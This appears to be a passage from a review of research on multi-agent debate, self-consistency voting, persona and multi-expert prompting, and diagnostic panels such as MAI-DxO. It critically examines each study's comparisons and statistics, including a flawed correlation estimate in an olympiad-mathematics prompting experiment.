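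With Gemini 2.0 Flash on MATH-500, this method scored 87.2% using about 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote of seven scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and ordinary debate scored 74.8% with 11,800. Yoa and colleagues also compared voting methods using nearly the same number of tokens. A vote over five runs of their method scored 88.0% with 5,400 tokens, 1.6 points more than the plain vote of seven. This comparison is better controlled than those in most studies of debate, but the lead is only eight problems, from one model on one test.

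It also leaves open what produced the saving. Much of it must come from stopping early on easy problems, and a vote could do the same by drawing extra samples only when the first answer looks doubtful. The critic and the supporter also use different prompts and temperatures, so framing may have contributed. Answer extraction seems to matter here too. GPT-4.1-mini, the other model tested, scored 73.0% alone on MATH-500 and 79.8% on a set of only the hardest problems, which is hard to explain unless something other than mathematical ability affected one of the scores. On that harder set, ordinary debate beat the vote by 86.4% to 84.7% but used about two and a half times as many tokens.

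### Debate and voting at equal computing time

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, provide the most favourable evidence for debate when methods are given equal computing time. They estimated each method's computing time, including the time a processor spends moving the model's weights in and out of memory, and compared methods at up to about twenty times the computing time of a single answer. Their main model was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, roughly nine times as large as the models in Choi and colleagues' main tests. The test was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

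They also included *mixture-of-agents*. In this method, several copies answer, each copy in the next layer reads those answers and writes a merged one, and a final copy merges the last layer's answers. Unlike debaters, the copies do not keep earlier exchanges in memory, so their prompts stay shorter as layers are added.

| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 68.7% |
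| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 copies, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Debate scored 1.3 points higher than the vote, a difference of 13 questions out of 1,000. Each score has a 95% margin of error of nearly three points either way. The uncertainty in the difference may be smaller than that, because all the methods answered the same questions, but the choice of settings adds some uncertainty. Wunderlich and colleagues tried many settings and report the best result for each method, so a method with more settings to vary has more chances of a lucky score. Debate has two, the number of agents and the number of rounds, while self-consistency has only the number of samples. Debate reached its 70.0% with four agents, and its accuracy fell when more were added.

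However, the vote had stopped improving at about ten samples, so a larger budget would probably not have closed the gap. A 70-billion-parameter model may also be better than a small one at distinguishing sound arguments from unsound ones, which could reconcile this result with the losses of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead is harder to attribute to chance. That method has no rounds in which agents defend or revise their own positions, so its advantage suggests that the benefit comes from having a capable model read several attempts and write a new answer, whether or not the agents debate first.

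## One model playing several experts

Multi-expert prompting resembles mixture-of-agents, except that each answer it merges comes from a different invented expert. In Microsoft's diagnostic panel, MAI-DxO, one model plays several doctors, each with a different job.

### Inventing the experts and merging their answers

In *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models*, Do, Duong and colleagues (2024) first ask the model to name the three roles that could answer a question most thoroughly and to describe each briefly. They then ask the model the original question as each expert in a separate call, so no expert sees another's answer. An earlier method, ExpertPrompting, used a single expert with a paragraph-long description. A one-sentence description worked about as well, scoring within 0.3 points of the longer version on both models tested.

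A fifth call merges the three answers. The procedure is based on the nominal group technique, a way of running meetings from the 1970s in which people write down ideas alone before they share, discuss and vote on them. The prompt takes the model through seven steps:

1. List the facts that more than half of the answers contain.
2. List the facts on which the answers conflict.
3. Resolve those conflicts, on the assumption that facts with more support are likely to be true.
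4. List the facts that only one answer contains.
5. Collect the facts from steps 1, 3 and 4.
6. Write a combined answer from them.
7. Choose the most factually correct and useful of the three original answers and the combined one.

The last step rarely changes anything, because the model chose the combined answer at least 92% of the time on every benchmark.

Do and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about a superstition from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of misconceptions. The model invents a superstition expert, a folklore historian and an animal behaviourist. The first two experts' answers mention bad luck, which is wrong according to the answer key, while the behaviourist answers that the superstition has no real impact. A majority vote would have picked bad luck. Multi-agent debate did pick it, as did universal self-consistency, in which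 the model picks the most consistent of several sampled answers. The merged answer was marked correct because it includes the behaviourist's point, although it also mentions bad luck.

The paper credits this success to keeping points that only one expert makes. If the model had listed the behaviourist's view as a conflict in step 2, the rule in step 3 would have favoured the two experts who were wrong. Step 4 can also preserve a false claim that only one expert makes, so one example can't show whether the step helps overall. Skipping step 4 lowered ChatGPT's TruthfulQA score from 89.4% to 86.9%, which suggests a modest benefit.

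### Experts, merging or extra text

The tests used ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo) and Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, a small downloadable model also from 2023. Both came before models that reason at length, so the results are a poor guide to how much the method would help a current model. On TruthfulQA, a specially trained version of ChatGPT judged whether each answer was true.

| Method | ChatGPT | Mistral |
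|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 68.1% | 76.0% |
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 70.4% | 78.7% |
| The same, with an instruction to be truthful | 77.6% | 82.7% |
| One answer, revised twice | 75.9% | 81.9% |
| One expert | 80.7% | 80.3% |
| Three plain answers at one temperature, seven-step merge | 78.4% | 80.2% |
| Three plain answers at three temperatures, seven-step merge | 72.2% | 81.7% |
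| Three experts, simple instruction to combine | 82.4% | not reported |
| Three experts, seven-step merge | 89.4% | 87.2% |

Revising one answer twice takes five calls, the same number as multi-expert prompting, and scored 13.5 points lower for ChatGPT and 5.3 lower for Mistral. The rows with three plain answers are closer controls because the answers are merged in the same way and the only difference is the lack of experts. In the first of these rows, ChatGPT ran at a temperature of zero, so its three answers must have been nearly identical. Merging them still raised its score by ten points over one direct answer. Most of that gain probably came from the extra pass, in which the model rereads its answers and is told to prefer what is factually correct. Replacing the plain answers with answers from three experts added another 11 points for ChatGPT and 7 for Mistral.

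Sampling the plain answers at three temperatures should make a fairer control, because the answers then differ. The experts beat this control by 17 points with ChatGPT and 5.5 with Mistral. But ChatGPT scored six points lower with three temperatures than with three near-copies of one answer. Nothing in the method explains this drop, so scores on this test may shift by several points when small details of the set-up change.

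The detailed merge also contributes, since ChatGPT scored seven points lower when the prompt simply told it to combine the three experts' answers instead of giving it the seven steps. Its score rose from 80.1% with one expert to 88.0% with two and 89.4% with three, then fell to 85.9% with five and 84.8% with ten. An ordinary vote shouldn't decline like this, but a merge that keeps points made by only one expert could, because each extra expert is another source of false claims.

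Multi-expert prompting looks less favourable when compared by token use. It used an average of 2,346 tokens per TruthfulQA question with ChatGPT, compared with 103 for one step-by-step answer and 964 for one expert. A control with the same number of tokens would pool about 22 step-by-step answers. The scoring may also favour merged answers, because an answer that reports a superstition and then adds that it has no effect covers both possibilities.

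The advantage disappears on multiple-choice tests of science, mathematics and other academic subjects. Do and colleagues ran ten such tests on each of two models, and a single step-by-step answer beat multi-expert prompting in 17 of the 20 comparisons and tied in another. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ChatGPT scored 79.9% with a step-by-step answer and 71.8% with the three experts. They call the results comparable, which is generous to their method, but also say the merge may be unnecessary for short answers. Listing agreed, disputed and unique points is more useful for writing an essay than for answering a multiple-choice question.

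ChatGPT compared pairs of answers to 528 open-ended questions. Averaged over the baselines, it judged the multi-expert answer more informative 75% of the time and more useful 76.5% of the time. Mistral's merged answers were more than twice as long as its other answers. When the other methods also had to write 170 tokens, the single expert did slightly better on informativeness, so some of the apparent gain in informativeness came from longer answers. Multi-expert prompting still led on usefulness.

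### Personas in a single conversation

A year earlier, *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) put all the experts into one response. In its method, *solo performance prompting*, the model lists useful participants, writes suggestions from each, and drafts an answer as a leader called "AI Assistant". It then writes the participants' criticisms and revises the draft. One task was to write a story that includes the answers to several trivia questions. For a question about the singer Jay Chou, GPT-4 created a Jay Chou fan as a participant, who named the last song on Chou's second album before the leader started writing.

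| GPT-4's score | Direct answer | Step-by-step | Solo performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story with 5 trivia answers | 74.6% | 67.1% | 79.9% |
| Story with 10 trivia answers | 77.0% | 68.5% | 84.7% |
| Word-association game (Codenames) | 75.4% | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Logic puzzles | 57.7% | 65.8% | 68.3% |

The gains are clear on the trivia stories, but the personas may not have caused them. The prompt also makes the model recall the relevant facts before it starts the story, and a prompt with no characters could do the same by asking for the trivia answers first. The persona prompt includes two worked examples, which the direct prompt lacks. On the logic puzzles, where step-by-step reasoning already helps, the personas add only another 2.5 points.

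Wang and colleagues tested whether the choice of personas matters. A version with the fixed personas "AI Assistant" and "Expert" scored lower on every task than one with invented specialists. However, the fixed version sometimes stopped before giving a final answer, as though waiting for a user to reply, which explains part of its lower score. Longer profiles for the invented specialists did not improve the results.

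The method did not help GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, which the paper compares to young children who have not yet learned to role-play. A simpler explanation for Llama 2 is that it couldn't follow a long prompt, since it often stopped after listing the participants. Multi-expert prompting did help GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, perhaps because it splits the work into separate calls, most of them less demanding.

### Microsoft's diagnostic panel

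In multi-expert prompting, every expert answers the whole question, so an experimenter can replace the experts with plain runs and compare the results. In MAI-DxO, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, each role produces something different. One model plays all five:

- *Dr. Hypothesis* keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
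- *Dr. Test-Chooser* picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading diagnoses.
- *Dr. Challenger* looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could rule it out.
- *Dr. Stewardship* proposes cheaper tests that would give the same information and vetoes expensive ones of little value.
- *Dr. Checklist* checks that test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

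After deliberating, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. The roles couldn't settle this by voting because they produce different kinds of output. One lists possible diseases, for example, while another objects to the price of a scan. The natural control is a single agent whose prompt lists all five duties without assigning them to characters.

Nori and colleagues built their test from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. Each starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second model has the full case file and gives the panel findings only on request, generating a plausible result if the file doesn't contain one. A third model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as correct. The cost includes $300 per visit plus the price of each test, taken from a large American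 health system's price list. The main results use OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025.

| | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, merged | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel without a budget scored 3.3 points higher than o3 alone, a difference of about ten cases that was not statistically significant. It also cost 40% less, which was a significant difference. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone focused narrowly on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the panel, the Dr. Hypothesis persona raised the possibility of a toxin in the hospital, which led to a question about hand sanitiser and the right diagnosis for $795.

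The prompt for o3 alone didn't mention cost. It only instructed the model to order enough tests and ask enough questions to reach a diagnosis. The panel's prompt includes a character whose whole job is to save money. Some of the saving may therefore come from mentioning money, and instructing o3 alone to prefer cheap tests might have achieved much of it.

The best accuracy, 85.5%, comes from running several panels and having another panel choose among their diagnoses. This was significantly better than one run of o3, but the paper gives no score for several runs of o3 merged in the same way, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the panel from the effect of repetition. Going from one panel to several added slightly more accuracy than going from o3 alone to one panel.

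Without a budget, the panel significantly improved the accuracy of every other model that Nori and colleagues report except o4-mini, and weaker models gained the most. They developed the panel mainly on GPT-4.1, using 248 of the cases, and its advantage held on the 56 recent cases they had kept aside, so it is unlikely that the gains came only from fitting the prompts to particular patients. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from having five roles and how much from the better instructions those roles contain.

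### The comparison with physicians

Microsoft also gave the 56 recent cases to 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, who were right 19.9% of the time at an average cost of $2,963. The headline claim that the panel is four times as accurate as physicians is based on this result. Seventeen of the physicians worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, but the journal selects cases for their difficulty and teaching value. In practice, a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist. The physicians also could not search online or use a language model, because they might have found the published cases. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

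None of the patients was healthy or had a minor complaint, so the test can't show how often the panel would diagnose a serious disease in someone who didn't have one. The physicians' low score is also weak evidence for panels, because o3 alone did almost as well as one panel. Whether a good model helps the doctors who use it is a separate question. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, describes one randomised trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and another in which it improved their decisions about managing patients.

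### Later tests of diagnostic panels

*GraphDx* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested MAI-DxO on three other models, using 200 cases based on medical exam questions (MedQA) and 200 from real hospital records (MIMIC-IV). A diagnosis counted as a success if a model scored it at least 8 out of 10.

| Model and cases | Success alone | Success with MAI-DxO | Cost alone | Cost with MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
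| DeepSeek-V3, MedQA | 67.8% | 75.0% | $1,063 | $2,460 |
| Kimi-k2, MedQA | 66.8% | 64.0% | $1,457 | $2,221 |
| Llama-3.3, MedQA | 65.7% | 50.3% | $1,857 | $3,029 |
| DeepSeek-V3, MIMIC-IV | 56.8% | 45.0% | $737 | $1,497 |
| Kimi-k2, MIMIC-IV | 54.2% | 45.0% | $1,041 | $957 |
| Llama-3.3, MIMIC-IV | 50.3% | 30.8% | $1,164 | $1,820 |

The panel was more accurate in one of six comparisons and cheaper in a different one. This conflicts with both of Microsoft's main findings, and with its report that weaker models benefit most. Tan and colleagues suggest that the panel's complicated prompts require a model that is very good at following instructions. They were promoting a rival system, so they had less reason than Microsoft to get the best out of MAI-DxO. Their models, cases and simulated patients also differed from Microsoft's. Still, the losses on hospital records are too large and consistent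 to dismiss, and they cast doubt on Microsoft's claim that the panel works with any model.

Their rival system scores possible diseases against a structured map of symptoms and tests. In one variant, they replaced the map with a structured summary that Llama-3.3 wrote from the conversation. Success on the MedQA cases still rose from 65.7% to 71.5%. Organised notes may provide some of the benefit that panels get from a character such as Dr. Hypothesis.

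*MeDxAgent* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of dividing up the work from the effect of better instructions. It splits a medical consultation among four agents, all running on GPT-4o, and raises average accuracy from 47.1% to 57.4%. Improving the questioning prompt alone, by asking for the patient's demographic details first and telling the model how many turns remained, raised accuracy to 51.7%. Changing how the system asks questions to distinguish between possible diagnoses brought it to 52.8%, and the full set of four agents added the last 4.6 points. Better instructions therefore account for more than half of the gain. Removing any agent lowered accuracy, and removing the one that summarises the consultation lowered it most.

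*CDPR* (2026) compares three other medical multi-agent systems with single models on sequential diagnosis. The three averaged between 37.9% and 39.8%, close to Qwen3-8B's 37.7% and below GPT-5.4's 45.3%. Because the comparison is between whole systems, it doesn't show how much the panels contributed. A single 4-billion-parameter model had the best average, rising from 34.4% to 47.4% after it was trained to choose useful tests. It also spent less on tests than any other system.

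### Perspectives inside one chain of reasoning

Reasoning models often question and correct themselves in their chains of thought. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that these chains work like a conversation between people with different personalities and expertise, and that this helps explain why the models reason well. If they are right, a persona prompt could be instructing the model to do something it already does.

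The researchers first collected chains of thought for 8,262 problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro look for signs of conversation. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's chains were 35 percentage points more likely to pose and answer questions than those of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base. They were also 21 points more likely to shift perspective. In one chemistry problem, Gemini identified five perspectives, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions.

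Gemini's counts agreed reasonably well with a human rater's. On transcripts of real debates with the speakers' names removed, it attributed words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. But a chain of thought, unlike those debates, may have only one speaker, since a person reasoning alone can also write "wait, that can't be right." The counts show that reasoning models question and contradict themselves more often, but dividing their reasoning into characters is an interpretation.

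In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues changed the model's behaviour directly. They used a smaller version of R1, with 8 billion parameters, and found an internal feature that becomes active on expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". The model then solved arithmetic puzzles in which it had to make a target number from a given set, such as 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

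This is good evidence that the feature affects reasoning, but weaker evidence that conversation does. Strengthening the feature also made the model check against the target about six more times per solution and backtrack more, so an expression of surprise may work simply because it prompts the model to check its work. Randomly chosen conversational features helped too, but only 4.2 points more than random non-conversational ones, a small part of the chosen feature's effect.

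In a third set of experiments, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on similar puzzles, with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. Self-questioning and comparison of conflicting approaches became more common in its output, although neither was rewarded. Some copies were first trained on written dialogues between characters, and others on monologues that solved the same problems correctly. After 40 steps of training, the dialogue group scored about 38% and the monologue group about 28%. With a small Llama model, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. Dialogue seems to be a useful starting point for learning to reason, though a Qwen model with neither kind of preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue group.

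Kim and colleagues take their findings as a reason to build groups of agents with diverse personalities and expertise, but the findings could equally suggest that such groups have less to add. Training keeps the kinds of self-questioning that lead to right answers, whereas a persona prompt reflects a user's guess about which perspectives will help. o3's small accuracy gain from Microsoft's panel fits this view, although o3 also had fewer errors to correct. DeepSeek's R1 fits it less well. Its chains of thought are the main evidence for an internal exchange, yet Microsoft reports that the panel significantly improved its accuracy too, at least over a bare prompt.

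An internal exchange also can't replace a pool of separate runs. The perspectives in one chain build on the same text and end in a single answer, so if that answer is wrong, there are no others to outvote it. Separate runs provide other answers, with or without personas. Kim and colleagues did not compare a reasoning model's performance with and without outside personas, so their experiments don't show whether personas would improve the answers from separate runs.

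## Four problem-solving strategies against eight identical prompts in olympiad mathematics

Problems with whole-number answers allow a cleaner test of framing than diagnoses or essays do. Software can count the answers, so an experimenter can fix the number of attempts and change only the prompts. Nitarach ran such a test in the five-hour competition described earlier, the third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize (AIMO 3), which set 50 olympiad-level problems on the data-science site Kaggle. The main model was gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the gpt-oss models, with 117 billion parameters.

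For each problem, the software started eight attempts at a temperature of 1. The model could write and run Python code in each attempt. If four attempts agreed on an answer greater than 1, the software cancelled the rest. Otherwise it held a vote, weighting each attempt by 1 + 1/(entropy + 0.1), where entropy measures how unsure the model was of its tokens. An attempt with an entropy of 0.1 counted as six votes, and one with an entropy of 0.9 counted as two.

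Nitarach wrote four main prompts:

- *Original*: restate the problem, consider several strategies, plan, carry out the plan and verify the answer.
- *Small cases first*: compute the answer for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, look for a pattern, state it precisely and prove it.
- *Work backwards*: list the constraints that the answer must satisfy, rule out impossibilities and build the answer from what remains.
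- *Classify then solve*: decide whether the problem is number theory, algebra, combinatorics or geometry, then apply the standard techniques for that type.

The original prompt is several times longer than the others and already contains much of their advice, such as trying concrete examples before generalising and working backwards when stuck. Only it gives the range of possible answers, 0 to 99,999. The experiment therefore compares one broad, detailed prompt with mixtures of that prompt and three short, narrow ones.

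### Scores and noise

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 8 original | 39.3 on average over 21 runs |
| 5 original, 1 of each other strategy | 40 |
| 3 original, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 classify | 40 |
| 2 of each | 38 |
| 8 small cases | 37 |
| 8 work backwards | 39 |
| 8 classify | 36 |
| 8 code-first (start by writing a program) | 41, 38, 34 |
| 8 equations-first (formalise, then write code) | 39 |

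The scores don't fall steadily as the prompts become more diverse, although Nitarach concludes that they do. The score is 39.3 with eight original prompts, 40 with five, 40 with three and 38 with two. The three mixes average 39.3, the same as the baseline.

The baseline runs had identical settings, yet their scores ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7. (The paper's log lists only 18 of the 21 runs, but those have the same average.) Another baseline run would have a 95% chance of scoring between about 36 and 43. Every mix and strategy scored in that range except in the last code-first run, and one baseline run also fell below it, at 34. A single run can be misleading, since code-first's first score, 41, was the highest of any alternative, but its average over three runs was 37.7.

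If the mixes vary from run to run as much as the baseline does, their average effect could range from a loss of about two points to a gain of about two. The data therefore show neither a clear gain nor a clear loss. Reliably detecting a one-point difference would take roughly 46 runs of each kind, and the competition allowed one submission a day.

The evidence is slightly stronger that the alternative strategies are weaker when used alone. Their seven runs average 37.7, which is 1.6 points below the baseline and just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. If that gap is real, the mixes did a little better than their component prompts would predict. Averaging the scores of each mix's component prompts gives an expected 38.2, about a point less than the mixes scored. That difference could also easily be chance, but it is what we would expect if variety made up for weaker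 prompts.

The test that Nitarach calls critical used a temperature of 0.5. Plain runs should differ less from one another at that setting, so a mix should have more to add. The equal mix scored 36 and the plain prompt scored 38. Each ran only once, and two runs of the same system would often differ by that much.

### The gap between the two models

The smaller, 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model averaged 31 with eight attempts, 8.3 points below the larger model. This difference is much larger than the noise. The larger model still scored 36 with only three attempts and a longer prompt.

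Nitarach's advice to use the strongest model that fits therefore has good support. But the gap doesn't show whether a competitor already using the larger model could gain an extra point by varying the prompts, and the experiment is too noisy to settle the question.

The best models are also much stronger than the ones in this experiment. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI model to earn a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026).

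### A correlation estimate that ignores the data

Nitarach explains the lack of improvement by arguing that attempts at a high temperature already make nearly uncorrelated errors, which would leave different prompts nothing to fix. The evidence is an estimate of correlation for each problem. If v of N attempts are right and p = v/N, the paper's formula is:

r = [v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

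The first term is the share of pairs in which both attempts are right. It can be written as p × (v − 1)/(N − 1), so the numerator is p × [(v − 1)/(N − 1) − v/N]. The bracket simplifies to −(1 − p)/(N − 1), which makes the numerator −p(1 − p)/(N − 1). Dividing by p(1 − p) leaves:

r = −1/(N − 1)

The number of right answers cancels out, so the formula always gives −0.5 for three attempts, −0.25 for five, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for sixteen. All 19 estimates in the paper equal −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of attempts the software counted, so they contain no information about the model's answers.

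The formula fails because it compares each problem's attempts with the average for that problem. If five of eight attempts are right, the average is 62.5%. Excluding one right attempt leaves four right out of seven, or 57%. This shortfall appears in any group that contains both right and wrong answers. Measuring correlation across problems requires comparing pairs of attempts with the average accuracy over the whole test. The formula is also undefined when all attempts are right or all are wrong, so the paper leaves those problems out, although errors coincide most there.

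The spread of the baseline scores suggests that errors are correlated. If every problem had the same 79% chance of being solved in each run, the scores would have a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.79 × 0.21), or 2.9. The actual standard deviation was 1.7, which implies that different runs tended to solve and miss the same problems, with a correlation of roughly 0.65 between two runs' results on a problem. Although this estimate is hard to reconcile with uncorrelated errors, it is imprecise and describes votes of eight instead of single attempts, so it can't be used to calculate an effective number of votes.

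The paper's figure of 69% for the larger model's single-attempt accuracy also assumes that attempts are independent. Nitarach calculated it from the average score, treating all problems as equally hard, rather than counting correct attempts. The same calculation reproduces the smaller model's single-attempt accuracy of 61% with eight attempts and 52% with 32. The apparent fall therefore follows from the model's lower score and isn't separate evidence that its attempts got worse.

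Nitarach also infers that wrong answers scatter over many values, but the formula contains no information about which wrong answers the model gave. Althoubi counted matches directly and found that, with reasoning turned on, two wrong answers from the same Qwen3 model matched 19% to 59% of the time, depending on the mathematics test and the model's size. Different prompts could still help where errors cluster.

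### Plans written for each problem

A general strategy may not suit a given problem, as counting small cases is little use in many geometry problems. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead tested plans written for each problem. GPT-5.2 proposed up to four plans for each competition problem, and the researchers kept 469 problems that a small model, Qwen3-4B, could solve with at least three distinct plans. They then had other models attempt each problem with each plan, and took votes over sets of solutions that were the same size but covered one, two or four plans.

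| Vote of 16 solutions | One plan | Two plans | Four plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 62.9% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% | 51.4% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 69.6% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with its own plans | 67.4% | 68.6% | 69.8% |

The single plan was chosen at random, so the average solution was equally good in every column and the gains must come from mixing plans. In an invented example, plan A gives the right answer 90% of the time. Plans B, C and D each give the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer, different for each plan, 50% of the time. A large vote using one random plan is right only if that plan is A, which happens 25% of the time. When all four plans contribute equally, the right answer gets 45% of the votes and each common wrong answer gets 12.5%, so the vote is right.

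This is the clearest evidence that mixing strategies can correct errors that resampling one strategy can't. But the control repeated one imposed plan 16 times, and there was no comparison with a vote over plain prompts. Such a vote may already capture some of the benefit, because a plain prompt lets the model choose a different approach on each attempt. The problems were also selected for having several workable approaches. The gain fell from 6.4 points to 2.4 when GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans.

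In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions by different approaches and another to write up one approach in three formats. The first copy was 11.7 points more accurate on problems where the model could carry out the alternative approaches. On 30 problems where it couldn't, the first copy was 3.5 points more accurate, which could have been due to chance.

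*GuidedSampling* (Handa, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) did include a plain baseline. Its method has a model list theorems or concepts that might help with a problem, then divides 100 attempts among them. On one problem about finding a maximum, 892 of 1,000 plain attempts used the same inequality and got the wrong answer. With the list of concepts, 77 of 1,000 used it. Averaged over the paper's tests, a vote was right 35.9% of the time with the concepts and 32.8% without them. This comparison is fairer than Lee and colleagues', although Handa and colleagues chose the number of concepts that gave the best results on the same tests.

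The method depends on the model generating several good ideas. On programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B averaged only 1.13 distinct ideas per problem and did worse with the method than with plain sampling. When it used ideas from Llama-3.2-3B, it did better than with plain sampling.

### Mixing words and programs

Changing how the model calculates can also make its attempts differ. Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, had models reason in words in half of their attempts and write a program in the other half. Programs avoid arithmetic slips but can represent the problem incorrectly. The tests covered five models and five sets of questions, with 40 attempts per question for every method.

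| Vote of 40 | All tests | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 84.6% | 74.2% |
| Programs only | 82.9% | 68.2% |
| Half and half | 85.6% | 76.0% |

The mix beat both pure methods even though programs alone did worse than words alone, which is the result Nitarach hoped for from the strategy prompts. The gain over words alone was small, but the mix had the higher average on every set of questions and for every model. It also used slightly fewer tokens. In AIMO 3, every attempt could combine reasoning with code, so the plain baseline already had this kind of variety.

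Agreement between the two methods also shows when to stop. Saparkhan and colleagues alternated between solving in words and solving with programs, and generally stopped when an answer from one method first matched an answer from the other. This took 4.3 attempts on average and scored 85.4%, slightly higher than the score from 40 attempts in words. Stopping when two attempts of the same kind agreed was less accurate.

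Other results give less reason to seek variety for its own sake. *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared eight prompting strategies on six models and six benchmarks, and found that plain step-by-step reasoning tended to perform best as the number of votes grew. *HeavySkill* (2026) used one small model to generate 256 chains of reasoning per competition problem, and found that selecting the most diverse chains worked about as well as selecting at random.

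### Right answers that lose the vote

Nitarach calls the difference between the oracle score and the vote's score *selection loss*, which occurs when right answers are outvoted. According to the competition's hosts, gpt-oss-120b would solve about 45.5 of 50 problems at least once in 20 attempts at each, and about 49 in 100 attempts. The best vote in Nitarach's runs scored 42.

The paper describes the gap between 42 and 45.5 as six points, but it is 3.5. Six is roughly the gap between 45.5 and the baseline average of 39.3, which is the fairer comparison because 42 was the luckiest result in 21 runs. Neither gap measures selection loss exactly, because the hosts' figure of 45.5 comes from a separate, private set of problems and is based on 20 attempts per problem instead of eight. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, eight attempts include a right answer 57% of the time and 20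 include one 88% of the time. Some of the gap therefore comes from right answers that eight attempts would not have produced.

Lee and colleagues' data allow a direct comparison of the oracle score and the vote, because both come from the same solutions. With 16 solutions over four plans, GPT-4o-mini found at least one right answer on 89.2% of problems, but the vote was right on 71.6%. Choosing the solution that a separate scoring model rated highest raised accuracy to 78.8%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the same scorer did worse than the vote, at 54.9% against 57.4%. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested having models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters judge their own attempts, and this did not beat repeated sampling with a vote when both used the same number of tokens.

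Strategy prompts often raise the oracle score without improving the vote. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* tested GPT-4o-mini on 399 short programming tasks, with 100 attempts at each. At least one attempt passed all the tests on 82.1% of tasks with a plain prompt, 82.6% with assigned roles such as "mentor" or "innovator", and 89.9% with strategy instructions. Adding lines from a nonsense poem gave 81.6%, so the benefit of the strategies came from their content, not just from changing the prompt. On competition mathematics, the strategies also raised the oracle score but did not consistently improve the majority vote.

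The oracle score matters more in programming because running tests can identify a correct answer that only one attempt found. But stronger models gained less. When models suggested their own ideas before writing code, the oracle score rose from 90.9% to 95.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and stayed at 96.3% for a 72-billion-parameter one.

Extra computation can still help a frontier model on harder problems. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave ten problems to GPT-6 Astra and to ProofCouncil, a system built on the same model. Astra solved seven for $36, and ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. ProofCouncil's budget would have paid for about 52 attempts by Astra alone at every problem, but First Proof did not test that.

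## Fifty personas on 23 small models

The strategy prompts in the mathematics experiments gave a model a way to approach a problem, whereas most personas only give it an identity, such as a lawyer, a physicist or a sceptic. A vote can lose more from less accurate agents than it gains from variety, so the first question is how a persona affects a single agent's accuracy.

### One persona, one model

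Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, gave open models 2,410 MMLU questions under 162 roles, covering 112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as mother or friend. The prompts included "You are a lawyer" and "You are talking to a fireman". Compared with having no role, most roles made no significant difference to accuracy, some lowered it, and none significantly raised it.

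Different roles did get different questions right, and picking the best role for each question with the answers known raised accuracy significantly. But this oracle score counts a question as correct if any of 162 attempts got it right, so even random changes to a model's answers would produce a high score. Programs that had to pick the role in advance often did no better than random choice.

Subject-expert personas did slightly better in *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), a later test of nine open models on 27 tasks. A matching persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Narrower expertise was not reliably better. With a niche expert persona (in Minoan civilisation, say, instead of history), Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11%.

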